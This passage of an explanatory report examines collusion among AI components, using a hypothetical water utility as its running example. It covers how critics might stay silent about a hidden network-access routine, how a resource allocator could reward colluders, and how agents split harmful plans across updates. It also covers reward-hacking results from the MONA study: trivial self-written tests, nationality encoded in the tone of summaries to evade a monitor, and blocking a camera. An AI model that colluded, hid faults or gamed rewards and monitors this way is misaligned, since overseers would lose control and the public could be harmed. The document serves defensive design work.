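The words "on the same proposals" matter most, because a critic that stayed silent about a known fault would score worse than an alternative that reported it, even if the proposer later returned the favour. Training gives the critic no credit for that favour and so pushes it towards reporting the fault.

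Christiano acknowledges that the guarantee has limits. It applies when the loss is convex, which roughly means that small improvements always lead towards the best solution, and large neural networks don't meet that condition. Training could also produce a model that colludes to pursue aims of its own, although in 2015 he saw little reason to expect this. The argument also covers only immediate scores. An agent rewarded at the end of a long task shared with others may learn to trade favours, because the favours then affect its score.

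### Whether unrelated goals put systems in conflict

One commenter in the 2022 discussion rejected Yudkowsky's second step. The commenter argued that two systems with different goals for remaking the universe both need power over it, so they are in a zero-sum contest. They might form an alliance, the commenter said, but only until one could overpower the other.

Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, pointed to an outcome in which both systems lose. The table compares systems whose goals are exactly opposed with systems whose goals are unrelated.

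| Outcome | Payoffs with opposed goals | Payoffs with unrelated goals |
|---|---|---|
| The first system gets everything | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| The second system gets everything | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| People shut down both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the systems can work together to avoid a shutdown and then toss a coin for control. If their goals are opposed, the coin toss is worth 0 to each, the same as a shutdown, so neither has a reason to cooperate. If their goals are unrelated, the toss is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to a shutdown. The contest is then not zero-sum, even though only one of them can win the toss.

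The first commenter replied that some party always wins in the long run, so the last row hardly matters. The commenter added that people would be just another player, and one system might as easily join them against the other system. For the water utility, though, the last row is a real possibility because the utility can switch off its components at any time, which gives even competing components a common interest in avoiding shutdown.

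The utility could make the scores zero-sum by giving a critic one point for each confirmed fault and taking one from the proposer. But if both components also care about staying in operation, they could still gain by cooperating. Christiano likewise describes such goals as only nearly opposed, since two learners may both do well if they can change the set-up of their game. Yudkowsky accepted that exactly opposite goals might give at least one system a reason to defect, but thought that current training methods could not reliably produce such goals.

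The suggestion that a system might side with people also partly withstands Yudkowsky's argument. His fourth step is that people must be able to predict a system before they can make a deal with it. But if a critic reports the access routine and identifies the lines of code, the engineer can check those lines without knowing why the critic reported them. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that such checks fail for systems whose plans depend on facts people don't know. The engineer can probably tell whether a pump update leaves a network connection open, but might not be able to judge a new water-treatment chemical the components invented.

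### Large ensembles and two-player games

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He agrees with Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble of components. For an unconstrained game between two players, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more capable. His example of such a game is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

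He offers this as a judgement, without a proof or a threshold for "large". It partly fits the game theory, because a deal between two players has to satisfy only two parties. But the components in a large ensemble would also have to differ, since copies could still behave like one player.

Dalrymple also relies on algorithms in which guesses can speed up the search but cannot make the answer wrong. *Branch and bound*, for example, searches for the best solution by discarding groups of options that it can show are worse than one already found. A bad guess about where to look first wastes time, but the answer is still correct. This measure doesn't require the components to oppose one another.

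The utility could use this for pump schedules. AI components would suggest where to search, and a conventional program would verify that every schedule keeps the tank levels and pressures within fixed limits. Even if all the components colluded, they could not get a schedule that broke those limits past the program, provided the program and its model of the plant were correct. The drawback is that engineers have to write the limits in mathematical form. A schedule that satisfies all of them could also still arrive in the same update as an access routine, because a limit on water pressure doesn't restrict network connections.

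### What the utility should assume

The utility can choose its assumptions without settling the argument about superintelligence. It should plan as if its seven copies will act together, because Yudkowsky's prediction depends least on theory in their case. For components built on different models, it can treat cooperation as possible and look for reasons why one of them would refuse.

Drexler objects to going further and assuming collusion everywhere, because that could lead people to abandon checks that would improve safety. The objection holds as long as people don't use the checks to justify giving the system more power. A critic that might collude can still catch ordinary dosing errors. But if the utility lets the installer change chlorine levels without an engineer because five critics approved, it is relying on the critics not to collude. If they do, an unsafe chlorine level could reach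 the water supply.

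## Dividing the work and the authority to act

A designer who can't rule out collusion can still limit what colluding components can do. The usual starting point is *decomposition*, dividing a task into parts that go to separate components. This isn't enough on its own. The water utility's starting design already divides the work among a proposer, critics and an installer, but they share one workspace, and all of them can reach the control network while a change is in progress. A colluding component can therefore do much more than its part of the work requires.

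### From one task to separate roles

A designer can decompose a task in four steps:

1. List the decisions in the task. At the utility, someone has to decide what to change, whether the change is safe, whether to install it, on which pumps and when, and whether to undo it if the plant misbehaves.
2. Assign each decision to proposing, choosing, executing or overseeing, and give no component two of these roles for the same piece of work.
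3. Define what passes from each role to the next.
4. Give each component only the permissions that its part needs, and withdraw them when the part is finished.

Designers easily neglect the third step, because language models can pass work to one another in ordinary prose. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's guide for the Australian government, gives the example of a chatbot that forwards an employee's travel request to a booking agent. The request doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of ticket, so the booking agent guesses and buys a business-class fare from the wrong city. If the chatbot has to fill in a form with fields for both details, the booking agent sees that they are empty and asks for the missing details.

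The utility's proposal form could list the pumps affected, the unit of every reading, any network connection the software opens and the procedure for undoing the change. Even the entries that seem obvious are worth writing down because, as *SquidAgent* (2026) points out, components that work on separate parts often have problems with shared naming conventions, formats and design decisions, which a single agent would settle as it worked.

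The table shows how the utility might divide its permissions.

| Role | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Write proposals and run them in a simulator | Any access to the control network |
| Five critics | Read the proposal and the plant manual, and write one review each | Editing the proposal or another critic's review |
| Engineer | Approve or reject a proposal | |
| Installer | Install one approved file, on named pumps, within a set period | Changing the file or installing anything else |
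| Overseer (new) | Read the running software and the sensors, and report to the engineer | Any change to the plant |

The overseer fills the role that nobody had in the starting design. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* suggests that overseers monitor budgets, milestones and regulatory compliance, and that people revise the plan in response to the overseers' reports.

A small conventional program enforces the installer's limits. When the engineer approves a file, the program computes a fingerprint, a number that in practice changes whenever the file does. It refuses to install any file with a different fingerprint. The program can't collude, though an attacker might still find a mistake in it.

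### Borrowed authority

Permissions can fail even when no two components collude. Suppose the proposer, which has no access to the control network, asks the installer to run a quick test there. If the installer agrees, the proposer has used the installer's access, possibly without the installer knowing why. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are especially prone to it because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

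They recommend that each component pass on only the part of its authority that the delegated task requires, and that the system check authorisation at every privileged action instead of once at the start. At the utility, the installer would act only on the engineer's recorded approval, whatever requests the other components sent. It would look up that approval again before acting on each pump, in case the engineer had withdrawn it.

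Components that can start other components need further limits. If the utility shuts down a proposer that has launched ten helpers, the helpers may keep running with nobody responsible for them. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down a component should also shut down all its helpers, that helpers should expire after a fixed time, and that the platform should cap their number. The cap also stops colluders from creating new members.

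### How many components a harmful plan needs

A designer can check what the division achieves by finding, for each harmful outcome, the smallest group of components that could cause it. The table does this for the routine that keeps the control network open. It assumes that the engineer acts on any objection but doesn't notice the routine without help.

| Group that colludes | Starting design | Divided design |
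|---|---|---|
| Installer alone | Adds the routine after approval | The program refuses the altered file |
| Proposer and five critics | The routine gets through, and nobody looks again | The routine gets through, but the overseer can report the open connection |
| Proposer, five critics and overseer | No overseer exists | The routine stays in place |

With separate roles, the smallest group that could succeed grows from one component to seven. If each component would join with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, the chance that the whole group joins falls from 0.5 to 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. But if all seven are copies that make the same choice, the chance stays at 0.5. If the utility gives the separate roles to such copies, more components could refuse, but a refusal is no more likely.

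The utility also cannot count on later roles to repair honest mistakes made in earlier ones. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

### Limiting the damage from a coalition that forms

Dividing authority also reduces what components can do if they succeed in colluding. This second benefit doesn't depend on any component refusing to join, so it is the more dependable of the two when the components are copies of the same model.

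*Staged installation* puts a change on a few machines first. Suppose the utility has 40 pumps and installs each update on 2, then 8 more, then the remaining 30, with a week of observation after each of the first two stages. If the overseer or the engineer catches a harmful change with a probability of 0.8 in each of those weeks, the expected number of pumps affected is

2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2² × 30 = 4.8,

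compared with 40 if the utility updated them all at once. The price is two weeks of delay, which could be serious in a dry summer. Staging also depends on the harm showing early. An access routine that does nothing until all 40 pumps have it would pass both weeks of observation.

*Change limits* cap how far and how fast a setting can move. The chlorine controller might accept only doses between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre, and no change of more than 0.1 in a day. Colluding components would then need five days to raise the dose from 1.0 to the upper limit, and the engineer could notice in that time. Both limits are necessary, because a daily limit alone would let the dose keep rising for months. The controller itself has to enforce them, in code that no component can edit.

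Budgets for money, computing time and messages work in a similar way, but a designer has to set them for the whole system as well as for each component. If each of the utility's eight components may use 10 hours of computing time a day, a coalition of six can use 60 hours a day.

*Reversible steps* let the utility undo a bad update. It can store the previous software and refuse any update that it cannot undo. But restoring the old version doesn't bring back water that customers have already drunk, or a password that the routine copied while it was running. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend sorting actions by risk. Automatic rules can handle small, reversible actions, while people review those that are large, irreversible or unfamiliar. This sorting also reduces the number of requests that reviewers must handle. People who face a constant stream of approval requests tend to trust the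 automated output and stop looking closely, so sending every step to the engineer may mean that each one gets less scrutiny.

### Components that control a shared resource

A component that controls something all the others need, such as computing time, passwords or places in the installation queue, can use that control to reward components that collude and punish those that don't. It therefore needs stricter checks than its assigned role suggests.

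In the earlier repeated-game example, payoffs of 10 for colluding, 18 for betraying and 2 after a betrayal meant that collusion required a discount factor of at least 0.5. If a component that allocates computing time gives loyal colluders enough extra to raise their payoff to 14, this threshold falls to (18 − 14)/(18 − 2) = 0.25. If it also cuts defectors' computing time enough to lower their later payoff from 2 to −6, the threshold falls to (18 − 14)/(18 + 6), or about 0.17. Critics with discount factors between 0.17 and 0.5 would have reported the plan before, but now have a reason to keep quiet.

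The simplest protection is to have no AI component that allocates computing time. A conventional program can share it out by a fixed rule, so no component can grant extra time as a favour. If the allocation needs judgement, the utility could require a second component to confirm each decision, log every allocation for the overseer, and guarantee each critic enough time to finish its review. It could also let critics report to the engineer without going through the allocator. Guaranteeing time reduces flexibility somewhat, because the time is wasted when a critic doesn't need it. The utility should also run separate tests for coalitions that include the allocator.

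### Whether hard tasks survive being split

All of this assumes that the separate parts can still do the job. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people or models can solve hard problems through many small tasks, none of which requires seeing the whole problem. If it were true in general, designers could limit what every component sees without making the system much less capable.

Dividing the work helps most when a task is very long and made of simple steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single-step subtasks, and adds that no single agent comes close. A component that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps has practically no chance of completing a million steps correctly. To have an even chance, it could make only about one mistake in 1.4 million steps. Splitting the task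 lets a designer check each step before the next begins.

That approach requires someone to know the steps. If a pump starts vibrating for no obvious reason, there is no ready list of subtasks, and working out how to divide the problem may be most of the work.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that components pass on summaries. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M a message that some component writes from C. Write I(Y; C) for the amount that C reveals about Y. A standard theorem of information theory, the *data processing inequality*, gives

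I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

The message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. If the proposer's summary of a pump's history leaves out a valve repair, a later component that receives only the summary can't recover that detail.

But the theorem applies to a perfect reader, and real models use long texts imperfectly. A single agent given the whole history might overlook the valve repair, while a component that reads only the repair log would probably find it. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that splitting the work becomes competitive as a single agent uses its material less well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* makes the same point about the sceptics' theorems, which hold only if an agent's accuracy at each step doesn't depend on how much text it reads.

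Tran and Kiela then tested the prediction with questions that require linking several facts, and gave each system the same total number of *thinking tokens*, the pieces of text a model writes while it reasons. At every budget except the smallest, which allowed hardly any reasoning, the single agent did best or was statistically tied for best. On questions with four linked facts and a budget of 500 tokens, one open model answered 38% correctly alone and 33% when a planner divided the question among workers in sequence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to do better with several agents on another set of questions, but they found that Google's interface didn't reliably control its thinking budget.

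### Gains and losses in controlled comparisons

The widest comparison shows that the effect of dividing work among agents depends mostly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, using the same tools and instructions and matched limits on computation. The table shows changes relative to the single agent on five of the paper's six benchmarks.

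| Task | Single agent's score | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 0.522 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. The planning tasks were harder to divide. To make an object in the game, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the materials and make the object. The multi-agent version assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking materials that every agent could already see. These agents used much of their budget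 on messages.

The utility's work contains both kinds of task. A pump schedule resembles the planning problem, since the right setting for one pump depends on all the others, so one component should probably write the whole schedule. Review is easier to divide. One critic could examine the chemical dosing, another the network connections and a third the electrical load. But dividing review this way makes collusion easier, which the accuracy figures don't show. If only one critic looks at network connections, the proposer can hide the access routine as long as that critic doesn't report it. The utility could assign two critics to each subject, or keep all five reading everything and give each a subject to examine more closely.

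Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The newest language models they used to build it were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. If the 45% threshold holds for later models, splitting work among agents will reduce performance on a growing share of tasks as single agents improve.

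*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published multi-agent designs with a single controller, all running on GPT-4.1. Over ten benchmarks, the single controller answered 76.7% of the questions correctly. One multi-agent design reached 79.7%, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points below the single controller. In one of those five, several agents discussed each answer before settling on it. In a sample of 371 arithmetic problems, the discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong ones into correct ones.

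One result supports a division like the utility's. Jarvis, a design that separates planning, choosing a model, executing and writing the response, solved 77 of 165 practical research tasks, compared with 62 for the single controller, and used 28% fewer tokens. These figures come from a single run, and Jarvis did worse overall than the single controller on the ten other benchmarks.

### What the single agent should be allowed

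The outcome of such comparisons depends heavily on what the single agent is allowed to do. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies for this problem and used one of them to illustrate it. In that study, a model answering once scored 67.0% on average, and five agents that debated scored 71.5%. A simple majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7%, so the gain came from asking five times, and the debate then reduced it.

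Across the nine studies, multi-agent systems scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single models that got several attempts or a comparable budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single attempt by one model, the advantage disappeared once the single model could try repeatedly.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents with the same evidence can't gain information by talking to one another, although the extra computation may still help them. The utility's five critics all read the same proposal and the same manual, so they wouldn't learn anything from a discussion that one careful critic couldn't learn alone. The utility therefore loses less by keeping the critics apart, which it already has reason to do.

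None of these comparisons included a component working against the system. They measure how well divided systems answer questions and complete tasks, so they show the loss in performance from division but not its safety benefit. A utility may accept losing two points of accuracy if division makes an access routine much harder to hide.

### The cost in tokens, money and time

The multi-agent designs of Kim and colleagues used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent on the same tasks. The design that used the fewest tokens had agents work separately without exchanging messages, and the one that used the most combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents.

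Delay usually grows less than cost because components can work at the same time. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) measured both in one application, where splitting the work doubled the cost of a query from about 1 US cent to 2 but raised the time to a complete answer by 31%, from 14.7 to 19.2 seconds. Parallel work can also be slower than using a single agent. *SquidAgent* attributes this to hidden dependencies between parts of the work, which become apparent only when the results don't fit together.

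For the utility, a few cents and seconds per proposal hardly matter. The larger burdens are the two weeks of staged installation, the engineer's time, and the work of writing and maintaining the permissions. For a company that answers millions of customer queries a day, the added expense and delay per query would matter more.

The effect of splitting also varies between models. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs and proves them correct, dividing the work into subgoals clearly helped Gemini 3 but made Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 less successful. A team that changes its underlying model should therefore repeat the comparison. The paper also mentions that people could follow the system's progress more easily when it worked through separate subgoals. The scores don't reflect this advantage, but it would help an overseer too.

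### Harmless parts that combine into harm

A coalition can try to get around the divided roles by spreading its plan across several proposals. For example, the utility's proposer might submit three updates over two months. The first opens a network connection for remote maintenance, the second keeps a password valid for longer, and the third shortens how long the plant keeps its access records. Each has a plausible purpose, so an honest critic might approve all three, but together they give the coalition lasting access that leaves little trace.

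An example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that dividing information can completely hide a result from anyone who sees only part of it. Three fair coin tosses each score 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Seeing two of the coins doesn't help anyone predict Y, because the third can still make the total odd or even, but someone who sees all three knows Y. The example concerns evidence that agents hold separately, but the same logic applies to harm. If the three parts of a plan are dangerous only in combination, a critic that sees two of them may be no better able to detect the danger than one that sees none.

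Reid and colleagues likewise warn that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system. They recommend checking the final result against the original request, as well as checking that each agent did its part. At the utility, the overseer could compare the whole running system with a list of the connections, passwords and records the plant should have. The overseer would then find the open connection, no matter how many updates were used to create it.

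This reply weakens the case for limiting what each component sees, because at least one component or person has to see everything. The utility can reduce the risk by letting the overseer observe the plant but not change it, and by having the engineer occasionally make the same comparison. It can't remove the risk that the overseer joins the plan.

### Whether one part becomes a general agent

A more basic objection is that a designer who splits AI into services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", losing the ability that made the system useful, or end up with a general intelligence inside one of the services, where the whole problem of making it safe remains. This version of the objection appears in the online discussion of Drexler's 2022 post under the name of Nate, meaning Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI. In his answer, Drexler calls the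 speaker "GTP-Nate", apparently a simulation of Soares, so the words may not be Soares's own.

Drexler replied that the objection confuses his forecast that AI will develop as a range of services with his argument about collusion, which doesn't assume that any component has limited intelligence. A designer can give every role to a highly capable general model and still divide authority among the roles.

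This approach addresses the loss of ability better than it addresses the general agent that remains. The utility can let one component, the proposer, write the entire pump schedule, which avoids the losses seen in the planning tasks, while other components keep the authority to approve and install it. But the proposer has more authority in practice than its permissions grant. Although it can't reach the control network itself, it writes the code that runs there, so once the engineer approves an update, the proposer can in effect do anything the update can do.

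The utility should therefore restrict the installed software as well as the components. If pump schedules run in an environment that can set pump speeds but can't open network connections, the access routine won't work even if everyone approves it. Such restrictions suit tasks with a narrow output. They help less when the output is a new chemical process or advice to a government, because the danger is that people will act on it.

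Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, an assessment of Drexler's 2019 report, raises the related concern that some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense drawn from many subjects. By Alexander's account, Drexler agrees that such tasks may require broad knowledge and the ability to learn along the way, but still regards the resulting system as a service. Alexander also suspects that if services are less effective than agents that pursue goals on their own, someone will eventually feel pressure to build the agents, though Drexler disagrees. The comparisons of single and divided systems partly support Alexander's worry, at least for tasks that don't split cleanly.

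### Separate services or a few general models

Drexler's forecast has held up less well than his argument about collusion. In 2019, he described AI as a growing collection of services, including services that develop new services, with agents as one type of product among many. In Alexander's illustration, nobody could ask a service that runs election campaigns to design a rocket. At the time, Google's translation system and its Go-playing program were separate.

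The field has instead produced a few large general models, as the critics who pointed to ChatGPT's identical copies argued. In the same forum debate, a defender of Drexler replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service because it answered requests and didn't pursue plans of its own. The defender added that human assistants are also general, yet companies still divide work among them.

Current practice supports part of each view. Developers do divide the labour, but often among instances of one general model and usually for speed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes Kimi's Agent Swarm, which divides a task among as many as 300 sub-agents. It also describes OpenAI documentation that recommends sub-agents for concrete, independent tasks but advises against them when a task needs frequent changes to shared data.

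A designer can't expect to buy a critic that knows only about chlorine, or an installer that knows only how to copy files. The utility's installer will probably run on a model that also understands network security and how people monitor AI systems. Its permissions still limit what it can do, as long as the software enforcing them has no flaw the model could find.

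## Restricting each component's goals, time horizon and subject matter

A designer can try to weaken a component's reasons for colluding by limiting its goals to its current task, preventing it from carrying anything over to the next task, and giving it little information about the system it works in. Permissions limit what a component can do, but they don't change those reasons.

### Why a short horizon weakens a pact

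Many collusive plans produce benefits only after a delay. When a critic at the water utility ignores the access routine, any benefit comes after it has finished its review, once the engineer has approved the update and the installer has put it on the pumps.

Suppose the critic earns 1 point for each fault it reports, and an open network connection would be worth 10 points to it a month later. Let *w* be the weight it puts on later points. Staying silent about the routine is worth 10*w* and reporting it is worth 1, so the critic reports it if *w* is below 0.1. A critic whose goal covers only the present review has a *w* of zero, so a promised benefit next month gives it no reason to stay silent.

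Steep discounting is less safe than a complete cut-off, because a large enough reward can offset even a small weight. If the connection were worth 1,000 points, the critic would report the routine only if *w* were below 0.001.

A cut-off also removes the later rewards and punishments that sustain collusion among components that meet repeatedly. It does not prevent collusion that benefits them immediately. If the utility gave the proposer and the critics a shared bonus whenever the engineer approved a proposal, even a critic with the shortest time horizon would gain by withholding its objections.

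### Bounded tasks and predictors without goals

Designers can give each component a task with fixed limits. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts AI systems that develop long-range goals and plans of global scope with tools that work on a given problem, use the computing resources assigned to them and finish by delivering an answer. The utility could give a critic 20 minutes of computing time to find as many faults as possible in one proposal, and score the critic on that review alone.

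These limits restrict what a critic can do, but they don't control its goals. A critic with a goal of its own could decide in the first few seconds to ignore the access routine. Staying silent is about the easiest way for a component to contribute to a collusive plan, so time limits hamper a proposer that has to devise a hidden routine far more than critics that only have to not report it.

Another approach is to train a component to predict instead of to achieve anything. Language models begin this way. Developers show the model a long text and adjust it to raise

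log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next piece of text. The text already exists, so the model can't raise its score by changing anything in the world.

In the 2022 discussion of his post, Drexler treated language models as evidence that a system can know a lot without pursuing goals. He argued that these models can simulate agents without being agents, and suggested that engineers might prompt strong predictors to simulate varied, short-lived agents when a task needs them.

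A predictor can still produce collusion without having collusion as a goal. If its input reads like a conversation among critics that are hiding a fault, an accurate continuation will hide the fault too. A commenter in the same discussion worried instead that a predictor might reveal dangerous information, such as the code of a powerful AI, by correctly answering a request for it.

Developers also rarely train models only to predict. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers increasingly train systems based on language models with multi-step *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and training makes it more likely to take those that earn more reward. The utility therefore shouldn't assume that its critics are pure predictors.

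### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A prediction can change events once people read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a deliberately pessimistic case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward by escaping human control, and can give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle in this position would give that answer.

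Their *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to. With a small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Call this event E, and let I be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. When E happens, an automatic process waits for the true value F and scores the answer *o* against it. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

S is a *proper scoring rule*, so the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving its honest expectation of F. A common example is −(F − o)². When people read the answer, I is 0 and the oracle gets nothing, whatever happens next. A manipulative answer works only if somebody reads it, so the oracle gets no reward for manipulating people.

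The oracle's best answer is therefore the value it would expect if nobody saw the answer. This is a poor forecast when publishing it changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction became public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the oracle publicly predicted 6 and the company earned 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward the oracle for finding self-fulfilling answers.

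The utility could ask each critic to predict how many faults a full manual inspection will find. For one proposal in 20, chosen at random, nobody would read the reviews, and engineers would inspect the proposal instead. A program would then compare their count with the critics' predictions. A critic that left the access routine out of its count would lose points whenever the inspection found the routine, and it would earn nothing for staying silent about the other 19 proposals.

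The utility would have to hide all five reviews together. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. The first oracle might then give the answer that is correct in a world where people read the second oracle's answer, and the safeguard would fail.

The design also needs questions that a program can score reliably and a scoring process that the oracle can't manipulate. If the manual inspection misses the access routine, a critic that stayed silent about it isn't penalized. Critics also learn slowly, because only hidden answers produce a score. At 200 proposals a year, each critic would get about ten scores, and the engineers would have to do ten full inspections without the critics' help.

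### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which people do read but which can only choose from a list L of answers that the designer considers safe. If L is a list of companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week, the reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

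An oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could give answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. An oracle's answers can also make themselves true, for instance if investors buy the shares it predicts will rise. The safest questions are therefore those whose best answer doesn't depend on how people react to it.

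Two such oracles could collude. Suppose the designer considers any message of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 messages, but needs to choose among 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. The designer has checked only the 32 individual messages, not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and one of those might get both oracles released. The designer can prevent this by scoring the first oracle and shutting it down before starting the second, but this requires a way to tell whether half an answer is correct on its own.

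A critic at the utility could be restricted to answering "no fault found" or "fault at line *n*", where *n* is any line of the proposal. It could then no longer sway the engineer with a persuasive review. But it could still collude by answering "no fault found" for a faulty proposal, because that answer has to be allowed. The engineer would also lose the critic's explanations, which are often the quickest way to see whether a reported fault is real.

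### How MONA removes credit for later effects

Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs suit components that answer questions. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", is a training method from Google DeepMind for components that take a series of actions. Researchers call an objective *myopic* if it gives a component no credit for effects beyond its current step or task.

The method targets *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. The three pump updates that each look harmless but together give a coalition lasting access have this structure.

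Let rᵢ be the reward at step *i*. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on each following step, and let Aᵢ be an overseer's estimate of how much the action at step *i* will help with the rest of the task. The methods then choose actions to maximise different quantities:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Purely myopic training: rᵢ

MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Ordinary training reinforces the choices that led to success at the third update, including the first update's harmless-looking maintenance connection. MONA instead trains the first update using only that update's own reward and the overseer's opinion of its usefulness. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

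To apply MONA to a neural network, the researchers split each recorded attempt into single steps before the usual training update, so that later rewards don't count towards earlier actions. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's present approval, but not later situations or rewards.

MONA does not remove the incentive to influence the overseer. If the utility used its critics' reviews as the approval signal, MONA would train the proposer to please the critics, and the method's safety would depend on the critics not colluding.

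### The three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards in the two environments that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, so the first model could make the coding easier by writing trivial tests. The training set had 649 problems. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to make a visible difference.

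After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

In the loan environment, the model summarised an application and then decided on it using only the summary. By design, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

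The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same facts more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's changed little.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for twice the reward.

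| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | High score on the model's own tests, poor score on separate high-quality tests | Lower score on its own tests, better score on the separate ones |
| Loans | Near-perfect score, by secretly using nationality | About 70% correct, roughly the most possible without nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7% | Never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9% |

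The Camera Dropbox percentages come from the original study's released data on neural-network agents. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, reports them.

These environments test coordination between earlier and later steps of one agent, which is not quite collusion between components. But the two steps in the loan task run on the same model, much like a proposer and a critic that are copies. Early in ordinary training, a copy of Gemini with no loan training could also infer nationality from the tone of the summaries. Later, the agent found a code that it could read better but the untrained copy could read less well. If the utility trained its proposer and critics together on the final outcome, they might develop a private code in the same way.

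### Where the approval comes from

MONA fails if the overseer bases approval on the actual outcome of the agent's action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model finish each application and used its result as the approval. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy reacted to that tone. The copy had no incentive to cooperate, so one component can exploit another without any agreement between them.

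They set out six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how people would finish the task, and approves what would help them | The agent can use only plans that people could carry out themselves |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent may make a poor action look useful |
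| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward from a hack without mentioning the hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
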